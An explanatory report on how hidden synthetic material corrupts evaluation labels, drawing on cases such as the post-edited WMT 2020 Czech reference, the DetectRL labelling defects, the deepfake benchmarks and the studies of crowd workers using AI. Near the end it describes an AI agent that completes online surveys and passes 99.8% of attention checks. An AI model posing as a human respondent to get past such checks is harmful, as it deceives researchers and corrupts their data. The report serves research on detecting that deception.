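# Keeping evaluation labels reliable when synthetic items cannot be detected

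## What ground truth means and when an item's origin matters

An evaluation set is a collection of items used to test what an AI system can do. An item can be a question, a document, an image or a recorded human judgement, and each has a label, the answer or category that counts as correct. The makers of these sets believe that much of the material comes from people or cameras. Language models and image generators now produce text and pictures that can be mistaken for human writing and real photographs, so that belief can be false without anyone noticing, and then the label may be false too.

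The scoring is simple arithmetic. For a test with one right answer per item,

accuracy = (number of items where the system's output matches the label) / (number of items)

so a system that matches 870 labels out of 1,000 scores 87%. Where answers are open-ended, a human or a model grades each one, either against a reference answer (a worked solution, usually by a person) or against a rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes a rubric as a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. Whatever the method, the score can be no better than the standard behind it. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. A system that answers those 30 items correctly loses three points for it, and a system that makes the same 30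 mistakes as the dataset gains three.

Ground truth usually means the correct labels, as opposed to the labels a dataset contains. The two can differ even when no generative model is involved. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), a re-examination of four popular image sets, found clear errors in the original labels, such as buses labeled "truck" in the driving dataset KITTI.

Some researchers doubt that there is a single truth to recover. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (2026) argues that any ground truth results from a series of decisions about whom to ask, what to include and which categories to use. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a consensus label and each annotator's own considered reading as competing definitions of ground truth. This doubt perhaps applies to only some questions about an item's origin. Whether a camera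 took a given picture is a matter of past fact, even if nobody can now establish it. But someone has to decide how much help a writer may take from a model before the text stops being human-written.

### Synthetic contamination and leakage

"Contamination" has two meanings in this field. It usually means leakage, where test items get into a model's training data and the model recalls answers instead of working them out. It can also mean synthetic contamination, where some items in an evaluation set are labeled as authentic (written by a person or captured by a camera) but come wholly or partly from a generative model.

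Leakage can be extensive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports experiments in which four public base models (models without chat training) read a few solved examples and a test question, then kept writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to reproduce other items from the same tests with their answers, covering 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. Marking the leaked items wrong cut its GSM8K score from 91 to 17. The GSM8K labels are still as accurate as before, but the model's ability can't be inferred from its original score. With synthetic contamination, the label itself can be wrong, and then even a model that has never seen the test will be marked incorrectly.

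Leakage and false origin need different remedies. To guard against leakage, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this in a testing programme that began in July 2026, using datasets that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secrecy does not correct a false origin. If a private collection of student essays includes two hundred written by a chatbot, those essays are still wrongly attributed to students.

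Avoiding one of these problems can make the other more likely. Older material is more likely to be human but has had years to enter models' training data, while a model may have written newer material that appeared too late to leak into existing models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) faced this trade-off in *Frontier models need only one text*, where they asked leading language models to tell human text from AI text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged as AI only one of 9,687 older documents whose human authorship the researchers trusted. To rule out leakage, they also tested news articles published after the models' release. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, had passed as human. The researchers could not tell whether these flags were errors, since nobody can verify who wrote the articles. Age does not guarantee human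 authorship either, and they left some web snippets from before 2022 out of the trusted set because the snippets carried AI-written summaries.

### Four relations between origin and label

How much harm a hidden synthetic item does depends on what its origin has to do with its label.

Sometimes the label is the item's origin, as in a deepfake-detection test where a detector must distinguish photographs from generated images. If a generated image is mislabeled as a photograph, a detector that correctly identifies it is scored as having raised a false alarm, and better detectors lose marks this way more often. Test makers who don't independently know an item's origin sometimes use another detector's verdict as the label. In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on a million web documents that Pangram had sorted into human and AI, and they call these "silver labels"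 to show that they are second best. This is a reasonable way to train a detector, but a test that used these labels as its standard would measure agreement with Pangram, including its mistakes.

In other tests, the origin is the reason to trust the label. A reference summary counts as a good answer because an expert wrote it, and a preference rating counts because a person read both texts and chose. A human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test, is meaningless unless people did the work. A model's answer in any of these places might be correct, but the evaluator would be comparing one model with another while reporting a comparison with people. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends both human baselines and checks of automated graders against human judgements, and both depend on people having produced the answers and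 judgements. Rajendhran and colleagues collected 50 short stories in person, from 17 computer science graduate students and faculty, because they expected crowdworkers to be more likely to use AI.

An item's origin can also determine whether the test set represents the population it is meant to represent. For example, a hospital might test a triage model on messages from patients, using doctors' judgements of urgency as labels, without knowing that a language model imitating patients wrote a tenth of the messages. Every label could still be right, since a message about crushing chest pain is urgent whoever wrote it. But imitated patients may write more clearly than real ones, leave out less and describe more typical symptoms, in which case the score would overstate how well the model will do with real patients. Evaluators call this a failure of external validity.

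*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) describes what the same fault could do outside a test. Some disaster-response systems map rescue requests collected from social media. Enough synthetic posts with plausible addresses would create a cluster of need that does not exist, and responders would send boats there.

For many items, the origin doesn't matter. The product of 17 and 24 is 408 whether a teacher or a chatbot wrote the question, and anyone can check it. The same is true of GSM8K problems whose answers someone has verified, though leakage can still ruin them as test items, as ERNIE's score shows.

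Whether an item's origin matters depends on the claim the evaluator is making. Even the origin of a checked arithmetic problem matters if the problem is in a set that is supposed to show what pupils ask an online tutor, because the claim is then about pupils. An item can also have more than one origin that matters. If a forum post has a human rating, the rating must come from a real person, and if the test is about forum users, the post must also come from a real user. To decide which origins to check, an evaluator therefore has to write down the claim before looking at the items.

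### Provenance and truth

Provenance is where an item came from, who or what made it, and what has happened to it since. It is separate from whether the item is true, though the two are easily confused. Zhou and Zhan illustrate the difference with examples from disasters. False rumours often come from people, a chatbot may relay an evacuation order accurately, and someone who really is trapped might use a language model to translate a plea for help or fix its grammar.

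Proof that a person wrote an item therefore establishes its label only in tests where the label is human authorship. In a test of factual claims, that proof doesn't show whether a claim is true, and a curator who removes every synthetic item will keep the human errors and lose some correct statements. Zhou and Zhan worry about the same problem in live use, where a detector used as a rejection rule suppresses real reports because someone tidied them up with AI.

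### Mixed items and the meaning of "human-written"

In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. The paper's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece on the ground that it gave Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Rajendhran and colleagues, who recount the episode, point out that the detector and the editor were answering different questions. One concerns who wrote the words, which they call prose provenance, and the other who came up with the ideas, or idea provenance. (Their own detector, IdeaLens, judged the ideas to be AI-generated as well, though they add that this is a prediction and no evidence of how the piece came about.)

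An item's ideas and prose can each come from a person or a model, which gives four combinations. Items with both human and machine input are mixed, and their label depends on whether the test maker is asking about the source of the ideas or the source of the prose.

| Ideas | Prose | Example | Label if words decide | Label if ideas decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | A letter someone writes unaided | Human | Human |
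| Model | Person | A story someone writes from a model's outline | Human | AI |
| Person | Model | An essay a student plans and a chatbot writes | AI | Human |
| Model | Model | A review a chatbot writes from a one-line request | AI | AI |

The 50 stories that Rajendhran and colleagues collected belong in the second row. The writers worked from outlines of AI-generated stories and never saw the stories themselves. Pangram flagged 8% of the writers' stories as AI, and IdeaLens flagged 68%. A test maker could call either figure good or bad, depending on the definition.

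Even the table oversimplifies, because a language model can contribute a little or a lot to a text. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues pooled label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI, however light the edit. In the lightest version of one benchmark, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a threshold, so Desai and colleagues concluded that they could not fairly score it on those documents. Zhou and Zhan, however, classify human posts that a model has proofread as human. A text with the same light correction is therefore labeled AI in one dataset and human in another, and each label is correct under its dataset's rule.

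If a dataset is described as "human-written" without a rule for what qualifies, there is no ground truth for items produced partly by a person and partly by a model, so their labels can't be right or wrong. A usable definition has to specify whether words or ideas count and how much editing is allowed. It also has to cover tools that people hardly think of as generative AI. Desai and colleagues, for example, excluded all non-English documents from their trusted human set because they suspected machine translation.

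### What "undetectable" can mean

A detector is a program or model that judges from content alone whether an item is synthetic. Whether a synthetic item is undetectable depends on the particular detector, the item's length, the generator and the date.

The detector's release date may affect accuracy most. Desai and colleagues gave the same plain instructions to models from different years, and accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Accuracy also varies among models from the same year, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from October 2026, reached 71% on the same sample. Short texts are harder for all of them. On disaster posts of a sentence or two, the best ready-made detector that Zhou and Zhan tried caught 3.6% of synthetic posts at a threshold meant to keep false alarms rare, but they used different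 detectors from Desai and colleagues, so the low rate can't be attributed to length alone. The generator matters too. Zhou and Zhan cite earlier work in which posts from a model fine-tuned on social media became much harder to catch when the detector had no access to that model.

A statement that a dataset "passed detection" is therefore incomplete without those four details. Items that passed a screen in 2024 may be easy to detect now, and a screen that works today may miss items from next year's generators.

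### What a hash and a digital signature prove

When an item's content cannot show its origin, the evidence has to come from records about the item. Most such records use two cryptographic tools.

A hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short string from it, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a sound function, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a curator publishes the hash of an evaluation set in March and a copy gives the same hash in November, the copy is identical to the March file. The published hash has to be stored where a tamperer cannot change it, or they could replace both the file and the hash. A match shows only that the file is unchanged, not that its contents are genuine, because a fabricated photograph can be hashed in the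 same way as a real one.

Software computes a digital signature from a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and the file, normally by using the file's hash. Anyone can check the signature against the file with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. Another record, such as a certificate from a trusted organisation, must connect the key to a named person or device. The signature alone does not establish when the file was signed. It also does not show whether the contents are true, since a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a deepfake on a screen.

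A signature is also only as strong as its algorithm, which became a practical worry in late 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected because they rest on different mathematics. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, had inferred from US government advice three days earlier that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. Common signature schemes such as Ed25519 depend on these curves, but standard hash functions such as SHA-256 do not. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's older guidance already specified the larger keys, so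 their reappearance might mean nothing.

Newer signature schemes carry risks too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK, though it affects no system in production. Anyone who signs evaluation records now and hopes to rely on them in ten years should expect to sign them again with a newer algorithm while the old signatures are still secure.

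## Machine-made material in test items and reference answers

The best-documented case of synthetic contamination dates from 2020, before chatbots were widely used, and concerns machine translation. Researchers often score a translation system by comparing its output with a reference translation, which a professional should produce without machine help. If the professional starts from a machine's draft, much of the draft's wording survives in the reference, and the system that produced the draft scores higher because its output resembles the reference.

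### The English-Czech reference of 2020

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition between translation systems. For its 2020 English-Czech test, the organizers had a professional agency translate 130 English news stories into Czech. The instructions required translation "from scratch" and warned that the organizers could detect post-editing (correcting a machine's draft) and would reject it. The agency post-edited anyway, and the organizers did not notice. *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* (Kloudová, Bojar and Popel, 2021) later identified the post-editing.

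Their suspicion began with an odd BLEU score. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with the reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the system's output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. A translation identical to the reference scores 100, but a good translation that uses different words can score 30 because the formula doesn't measure meaning.

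ONLINE-B, an online translation service that WMT keeps anonymous, scored highest of any machine against the official reference. This was strange, because human judges had rated CUNI-DocTransformer, a system from Charles University in Prague, far higher. Kloudová and colleagues had two more professionals translate the whole test, and CUNI-DocTransformer outscored ONLINE-B against both new references.

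| Measure | ONLINE-B | CUNI-DocTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU on the official reference (REF1) | 41.11 | 35.88 |
| BLEU on the first new reference (REF2) | 31.08 | 36.50 |
| BLEU on the second new reference (REF3) | 26.39 | 30.17 |
| Average human rating, made without a reference | 70.5 | 82.8 |

CUNI-DocTransformer scores about the same on REF1 and REF2, while ONLINE-B loses ten points.

To find the stories that the agency had most probably post-edited, the researchers computed two differences for each document:

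Detection1 = BLEU(ONLINE-B against REF1) − BLEU(CUNI-DocTransformer against REF1)

Detection2 = BLEU(REF1 against ONLINE-B) − BLEU(REF1 against REF2 and REF3 together)

Detection1 needs a second good system that the translator could not have used. CUNI-DocTransformer qualified because, as far as the researchers knew, it was not yet online when the agency did the work. An independent reference would usually be closer to the better system, CUNI-DocTransformer, so a reference closer to ONLINE-B is suspicious. This was the case for 104 of the 130 documents. Detection2 compares the official reference with ONLINE-B's output and with other people's translations, and it ranked the documents in much the same order.

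Neither formula proves anything about a single document. The researchers found no trace of post-editing in the three stories with the most negative Detection1 scores, but ONLINE-B had translated those stories badly, so the translator may have discarded the draft and started again. Similarity to other human translations would have been a worse guide. In 96 documents, ONLINE-B's raw output was closer to the two new references than the agency's edited version was, perhaps because the editor had made the text less literal or tried to disguise its origin. The new references are not certain to be free of machine translation either, since Kloudová and colleagues call it a hypothesis that REF2's translator used none.

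The more convincing evidence came from mistakes. The researchers took the 27 sentences that overlapped most with ONLINE-B and compared them with the English. The source names a company called Endeavor Group Holdings, ONLINE-B misspelled it "Endeavour", and the reference has the same misspelling. Another story mentions an invitation to a "Taco Tuesday" dinner at a mansion. ONLINE-B put the dinner near the mansion, and the post-editor, by adding one preposition, turned Taco Tuesday into what sounds like the name of a restaurant. Two translators will often choose the same correct word, but they seldom make the same mistake. After the investigation, the agency acknowledged the post-editing. (Popel had built CUNI-DocTransformer, so the researchers had a stake in the result, but the admission settles the matter.)

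WMT's official ranking remained valid because its human raters judged each Czech translation against the English source rather than the reference, so ONLINE-B gained nothing from resembling REF1. The raters also scored REF1, without knowing it was the reference, and gave it 85.6, the highest score of all. Kloudová and colleagues hired a second panel of 18 judges to rate 90 of the stories, and this panel put the three translations in the same order.

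The contamination did affect one comparison that those ratings seem to support. REF1 represented human translation in the comparison with machines, and it was rated above them. But it was a mixed item, so its rating is weak evidence of how an unaided translator would have done. BLEU scores computed on the official 2020 reference are also biased towards ONLINE-B, and presumably towards any system with similar wording.

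### Disclosed and suspected machine translation

Machine involvement alone no longer discredits a reference. WMT24++, a widely used translation test, openly consists of post-edited translations. One argument for this is that unaided human references have lost much of their authority. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's expert ratings from 2022 to 2024, which rated the human reference alongside the translation systems. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

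*In the Blind* (2026) uses a language model instead of a human translator to write a "pseudo-reference" for each document. Because this is disclosed, readers can ask which model wrote the reference and whether a related model is among the systems being tested, which nobody could ask about the Czech reference in 2020. Even with disclosure, a pseudo-reference from one developer's model may well favor that developer's other models.

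Changing the scoring method helps in part. BLEU rewards shared wording, whereas newer metrics such as COMET use neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) cites earlier work on speech translation in which post-edited references seemed to inflate BLEU but not COMET. But learned metrics have trouble with errors like "Endeavour". When Kim and colleagues replaced names in a reference with other names, the two strongest metrics they tried still scored the same translation higher against the falsified reference than against the original in 23% and 27% of segments. Such name errors changed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems. A learned metric may therefore not compensate for a machine's mistake in a name that a post-editor overlooks.

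In other reference sets, undisclosed machine translation is suspected but not confirmed. FLORES, a set of Wikipedia sentences that professionals translated into more than 200 languages, is the standard test for many of those languages. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) had native speakers review the translations in four languages. The Hausa reviewers found many sentences so incoherent that they suspected machine translation. For instance, the name of the organization Planned Parenthood had been translated literally, as a phrase about parents who are planned. The researchers ran the English sentences through Google Translate and found several of the same wrong word choices in its output.

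The same argument from shared mistakes exposed the Czech reference, but it is much weaker here. Few sentences matched exactly, and Google Translate may have changed since the translators worked. Several of its current translations were better than those in the dataset, and the researchers tested no other tool. A hurried person can also translate a name word for word. No translator or agency has admitted using machine translation, and nobody has measured how the suspected sentences affected published scores.

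The number of corrections also does not show whether people or machines wrote the sentences. The reviewers changed 632 of the 997 Hausa sentences in the development file, but only 70 of the 1,012 in the second file, which researchers normally use for final scores. The corrections in the second file were heavier, so the reviewers may have corrected only its worst sentences.

A machine-made reference biases tests of translation quality, and in research on telling human from machine translation, it makes the "human" label wrong. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) takes its human examples from FLORES+, the current version of FLORES, and three other collections. It acknowledges that its authors cannot rule out that some of the translations began as machine output, which does not confirm that any of these collections contain machine output.

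### Mislabeled records and leftover chatbot phrases in DetectRL

Researchers have found two separate defects in DetectRL, a 2024 benchmark for detectors of AI text, and both are confirmed. DetectRL pairs human abstracts, news articles, stories and reviews with versions by four language models of that period. Benchmarks of this kind should have more reliable labels, because their makers generate the machine text themselves and know which texts are machine-made.

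Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, reported the first in October 2026. In one of DetectRL's ready-made evaluation sets, 336 of 1,008 records labeled human contain machine text. In the matching training set, the same is true of 10,847 of 32,574. (The paper's main text describes the error the other way round, as human text labeled machine, but the appendix gives the counts and explains the check.)

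Shill and Nandi established this without a detector. DetectRL also publishes its source corpus, where each record holds a human document and a machine document in separate fields, so they could match the suspect records to it and measure how many three-character sequences the texts shared. The human and machine fields were correct in the source corpus, so the error arose when someone assembled the ready-made sets. The share is almost exactly a third in both, which looks more like a systematic error in a script than scattered individual mistakes.

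A perfect detector would flag all 336 of those records, and its false positive rate on the benchmark would be one third. If a detector were trained on the matching set, a third of its "human" examples would be machine text. Shill and Nandi avoided the problem by drawing their own sample from the source corpus. Their sampling program repeats the character check on every run and rejects any sample that fails. They did not recompute other people's results, so the size of the error in the published scores is unknown.

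Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, had found the other defect in November 2025, in which the labels are right but the text is faulty. DetectRL includes the models' replies with the chat around them, so an "abstract" may open with a sentence announcing an abstract. Some "reviews" are refusals to write a review. Google's PaLM refused 396 of 700 creative-writing requests made in one format, and the refusals went into the dataset as samples of machine prose.

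Dingfelder and Riess noticed the pattern while reading through the data, then wrote search expressions to count it. Of 56,000 entries, 20,325 matched. The four models differed enormously:

| Model | Matching entries | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,796 | Openings such as "Here is" |
| PaLM | 4,252 | Refusals |
| Llama-2-70b | 1,990 | Openings such as "Here is" |
| ChatGPT | 287 | Words from the task, such as "article title" |

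The matches for Claude-instant make up 98.5% of its data. The total is probably a little too high, because some of the searches also match phrases they were not meant to catch, and the researchers did not correct for that.

A detector trained on such data can learn to recognize the opening phrase and little else. To test this, Dingfelder and Riess trained one detector on the original Claude data and another on a cleaned version. They then added a stock opening, announcing a seven-sentence abstract, to 560 human-written texts. The first detector had been 99.9% accurate on ordinary test data, but it classified only 68 of the 560 texts (12.1%) as human. The detector trained on cleaned data classified 544 (97.1%) as human.

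There is little evidence that DetectRL's published scores are inflated. When the researchers trained detectors on abstracts and tested them on other kinds of text, the detector trained on the original data did no worse than the one trained on cleaned data (80.7% accuracy against 78.5% on the original test data). The phrases make a detector easy to fool, but they apparently don't stop it from learning more general signs. The full benchmark still needs to be rerun on the cleaned data.

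The search expressions used for cleaning removed too much from some entries and too little from others, so the researchers told another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to cut the leftover phrases from those entries and change nothing else. The label "AI" is still correct for these entries, but the label that names a single generator is slightly less certain.

### How image, audio and video benchmarks decide what is real

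For photographs and recordings, the label "real" is harder to establish than the label "synthetic". Anyone who generates an image knows that it is synthetic, but confirming that a picture from the internet is a photograph requires tracing where it came from.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from media that the public flagged as suspicious during 2024, mostly through TrueMedia.org, a free checking service that journalists used. The set holds 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. A team of seven, four of them interns, labeled each item "real", "fake" or "unknown", and left the unknowns out of the benchmark.

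Under the labeling rules that Chandra and colleagues published in March 2025, the evidence accepted for the label "real" varied widely in strength. The strongest was confirmation from an original source or a professional fact-checker that there had been no AI manipulation. For images without obvious signs of AI, the labelers ran a reverse image search. A match on the social media account of a reputable organization, such as NBC or the White House, was enough for "real", and so was a match on a little-known site that credited a news agency, if the credit checked out. When the only match was an ordinary social media post, the labelers read the comments for clues and could mark the picture real if it seemed credible. For video, one listed sign of authenticity was crisp lip movement that matched the sound perfectly.

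That last sign relies on judging the video's content, so a fake made with a good enough lip-sync program would pass and enter the benchmark as a real video.

The team's leader checked about a tenth of the labels, leaving out the leader's own. The results suggest careful work:

| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels checked | 243 | 342 | 269 |
| Labels in dispute | 6.6% | 7.9% | 9% |
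| One person chose real, the other fake | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| One person chose real, the other unknown | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3% |
| One person chose fake, the other unknown | 0.8% | 3.8% | 6% |

Most of the disagreements were about whether an item could be identified as real or fake. The agreement figures measure consistency rather than correctness, since two people who follow the same rule will both mislabel a fake that satisfies it. Chandra and colleagues infer from these figures that a detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy on the benchmark, which is reasonable only if the shared rules are sound.

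Leaving out the unknowns also makes the test easier than detecting fakes in the real world. An image that no fact-checker had traced counted as fake if it showed at least three visible signs of AI, such as waxy skin or merged fingers. A flawless fake with no known source would therefore be labeled unknown and left out. The audio labels are more directly circular because some of them depend on detectors. When sources could not settle whether a recording was real, the labelers called it fake only if it had some audible or contextual sign of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also called it fake. A fake voice that fooled those detectors could not be labeled fake under this rule. The researchers defend the rule by arguing that nobody can otherwise tell a synthetic voice from a skilled impersonator, and they list the resulting link between labels and detectors as a limitation. The best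 commercial audio detector reached 89% accuracy, compared with 78% for video, and some of that difference may come from the labeling.

Clerical errors are also possible. The March 2025 version of the paper reported 1,208 real images and 767 fakes, and a later version swaps the numbers. A result in both versions supports the correction. One detector called nearly every image fake, and 63% of the images it called fake were fake. That is close to the 61% share of fakes in the corrected counts and far from the 39% share in the original counts.

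The benchmark that Microsoft, Northwestern University and the human rights group WITNESS released in July 2025 uses more modest labels for some of its items. Its makers generated more than 50,000 of the items themselves, so those labels are about as certain as labels can be. But *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) limits the labels for suspicious media from journalists and human rights workers to "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" and "inconsistent", the last for cases without a conclusive result. "Likely-authentic" means that experts looked for evidence of manipulation and found none. This is weaker than "real", and I think more accurate for material whose history nobody has traced.

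Larger benchmarks cannot trace their pictures one by one. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in September 2026 with 1.43 million images, takes its photographs from existing web collections. Gushchin and colleagues started with 13 million candidates and kept 2.9 million after removing duplicates, watermarked pictures, collages and poor-quality images. This filtering prevents detectors from relying on watermarks, but it doesn't show that the remaining images came from a camera. For that, the benchmark relies largely on the age of its sources. Two of the three collections date from 2021, before image generators were in common use, and the third dates from 2023, when they were no longer rare. Gushchin and colleagues also report that even mild image processing hurts detectors' performance, largely by causing more false alarms on real photographs, though some of those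 alarms may have been correct if the collections included generated pictures.

A benchmark also needs newer photographs, since old ones are a poor test for images from today's cameras, but the date of a newer photograph can't show that it is real. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a test set built partly from the photo-sharing sites Pexels and Pixabay, with AI-generated images removed by hand. How well that worked depends on what information the curators had. In an online experiment reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult pictures into real and generated and were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They spent an average of seven seconds on each response. A curator with more time and access to the uploader's history should do better, but one who has only the picture may not do much better, and any generated image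 that a curator misses will be labeled "real".

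## Annotators and human baselines that rely on AI

### Why a rating leaves no trace

Many labels give a curator nothing to examine for signs of AI use, unlike a suspect translation or photograph. An annotator (someone who labels data, usually for pay) often just ticks "toxic" or "not toxic", or picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a choice copied from a chatbot looks the same as one made by somebody who thought about the question.

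Content detectors rely on many slight differences between human and machine word choices. A hundred-word paragraph contains a hundred such choices, but a yes-or-no label is a single choice. Suppose a model calls a certain comment toxic 90% of the time, people call it toxic 30% of the time, and one annotator in five copies the model. When an annotator marks the comment toxic, the probability that the annotator copied the model rises from 20% to 43%, which isn't enough to accuse anyone. On a comment where people and the model usually agree, the probability hardly changes. The calculation also requires knowing how often people would call the comment toxic, which is what the evaluator hired annotators to find out.

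Evidence of AI use therefore has to come from how someone worked or from patterns across many of their answers. Even for written survey answers, *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) finds the signal in a respondent's answers taken together, not in any single one.

### How often crowd workers use AI

Researchers often hire annotators through crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do small online tasks for pay. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, most often to evaluate model output. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share whose workers used AI is probably higher, since more experienced researchers noticed it more often.

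In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early direct estimate of how often crowd workers submit AI-written text. Around 1 June 2023, they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to condense abstracts of medical papers to about 100 words, which produced 46 distinct summaries. They then trained a classifier on human summaries of the same abstracts, taken from a study published in 2019, and 320 summaries written by ChatGPT. The classifier was 99% accurate in testing. It labeled 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. The often-quoted range of 33–46% comes from these two thresholds. Sampling error widens it to roughly 20–61%.

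The task page also recorded every keystroke and paste, which gave the researchers an independent check on the classifier. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier correctly classified all five as human. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of human summaries would still get all five right about once in 13 tries. The 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the abstract provide stronger evidence, since the pasted text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged 10 of them.

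### Requests and technical hurdles

In July 2023 the same group, with colleagues from Microsoft and from Prolific itself, repeated the task on Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, first estimated AI use at 33% to 35% when the instructions did not mention it. They then assigned 720 workers at random to nine versions of the task. Some workers read an indirect request to use their own words, and others read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI. Some saw the abstract as an image, so that they could not copy its text, and others could not copy or paste at all. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

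| | No hurdle | Abstract as image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI and also making it harder to use nearly halved AI use. Asking them afterwards whether they had done so worked less well. Of the 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in text from ChatGPT's interface, only 11 admitted using it.

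The measures also had drawbacks. Pasting is one of the best signs of AI use, so disabling it makes the remaining users harder to find. AI summaries retained more of the abstracts' important keywords than human ones did (40% against 31%), and a direct request not to use AI lowered keyword retention by about 6%. The summaries with fewer keywords are still better data for researchers who want to know how people summarize. The AI summaries were also much more alike, which matters in any study of how much people differ.

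In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for AI use in a short survey about drones and privacy. They recruited 250 people in July and August 2025 and logged keystrokes, pastes and switches between browser tabs. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey text and pasted in outside text of at least ten words, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met this rule for suspected AI use, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Four in ten of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been independent people.

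The fall in detected AI use on Prolific, from about 33% in 2023 to 8% in 2025, could reflect differences between the two studies rather than more scrupulous workers. The first asked workers to summarize medical abstracts, which is tedious and easy to delegate, while the second was a survey that asked for short opinions. The studies also detected AI in different ways, and the measured rate depends heavily on the detection rule. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open question, but people also copy a word to look it up. In Xu and Malkin's main conditions, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once, while the stricter rule flagged only 23%.

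On Prolific, the suspected rate of AI use was 8% among people who weren't asked to avoid AI and zero among those who were, but with 50 people per group the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for 51 participants and judged that at least 27.5% still used AI. Without paste records they had to judge this differently, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with 83.7%. A different problem also appeared in this group, where 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Nearly 14% sent no keystroke data, which suggests that they had altered or switched off the recording script.

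All of this evidence concerns written answers. Suspected AI users also differed from other participants on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions, but Xu and Malkin could not tell whether a model had chosen the suspected users' answers or those users had clicked carelessly.

### Agents that complete whole surveys

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that can complete a survey on its own. According to *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026), the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer that catch people who aren't reading.

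In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that passing a single survey is far easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks each member's devices and behavior over many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence that many apparent bots are people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money.

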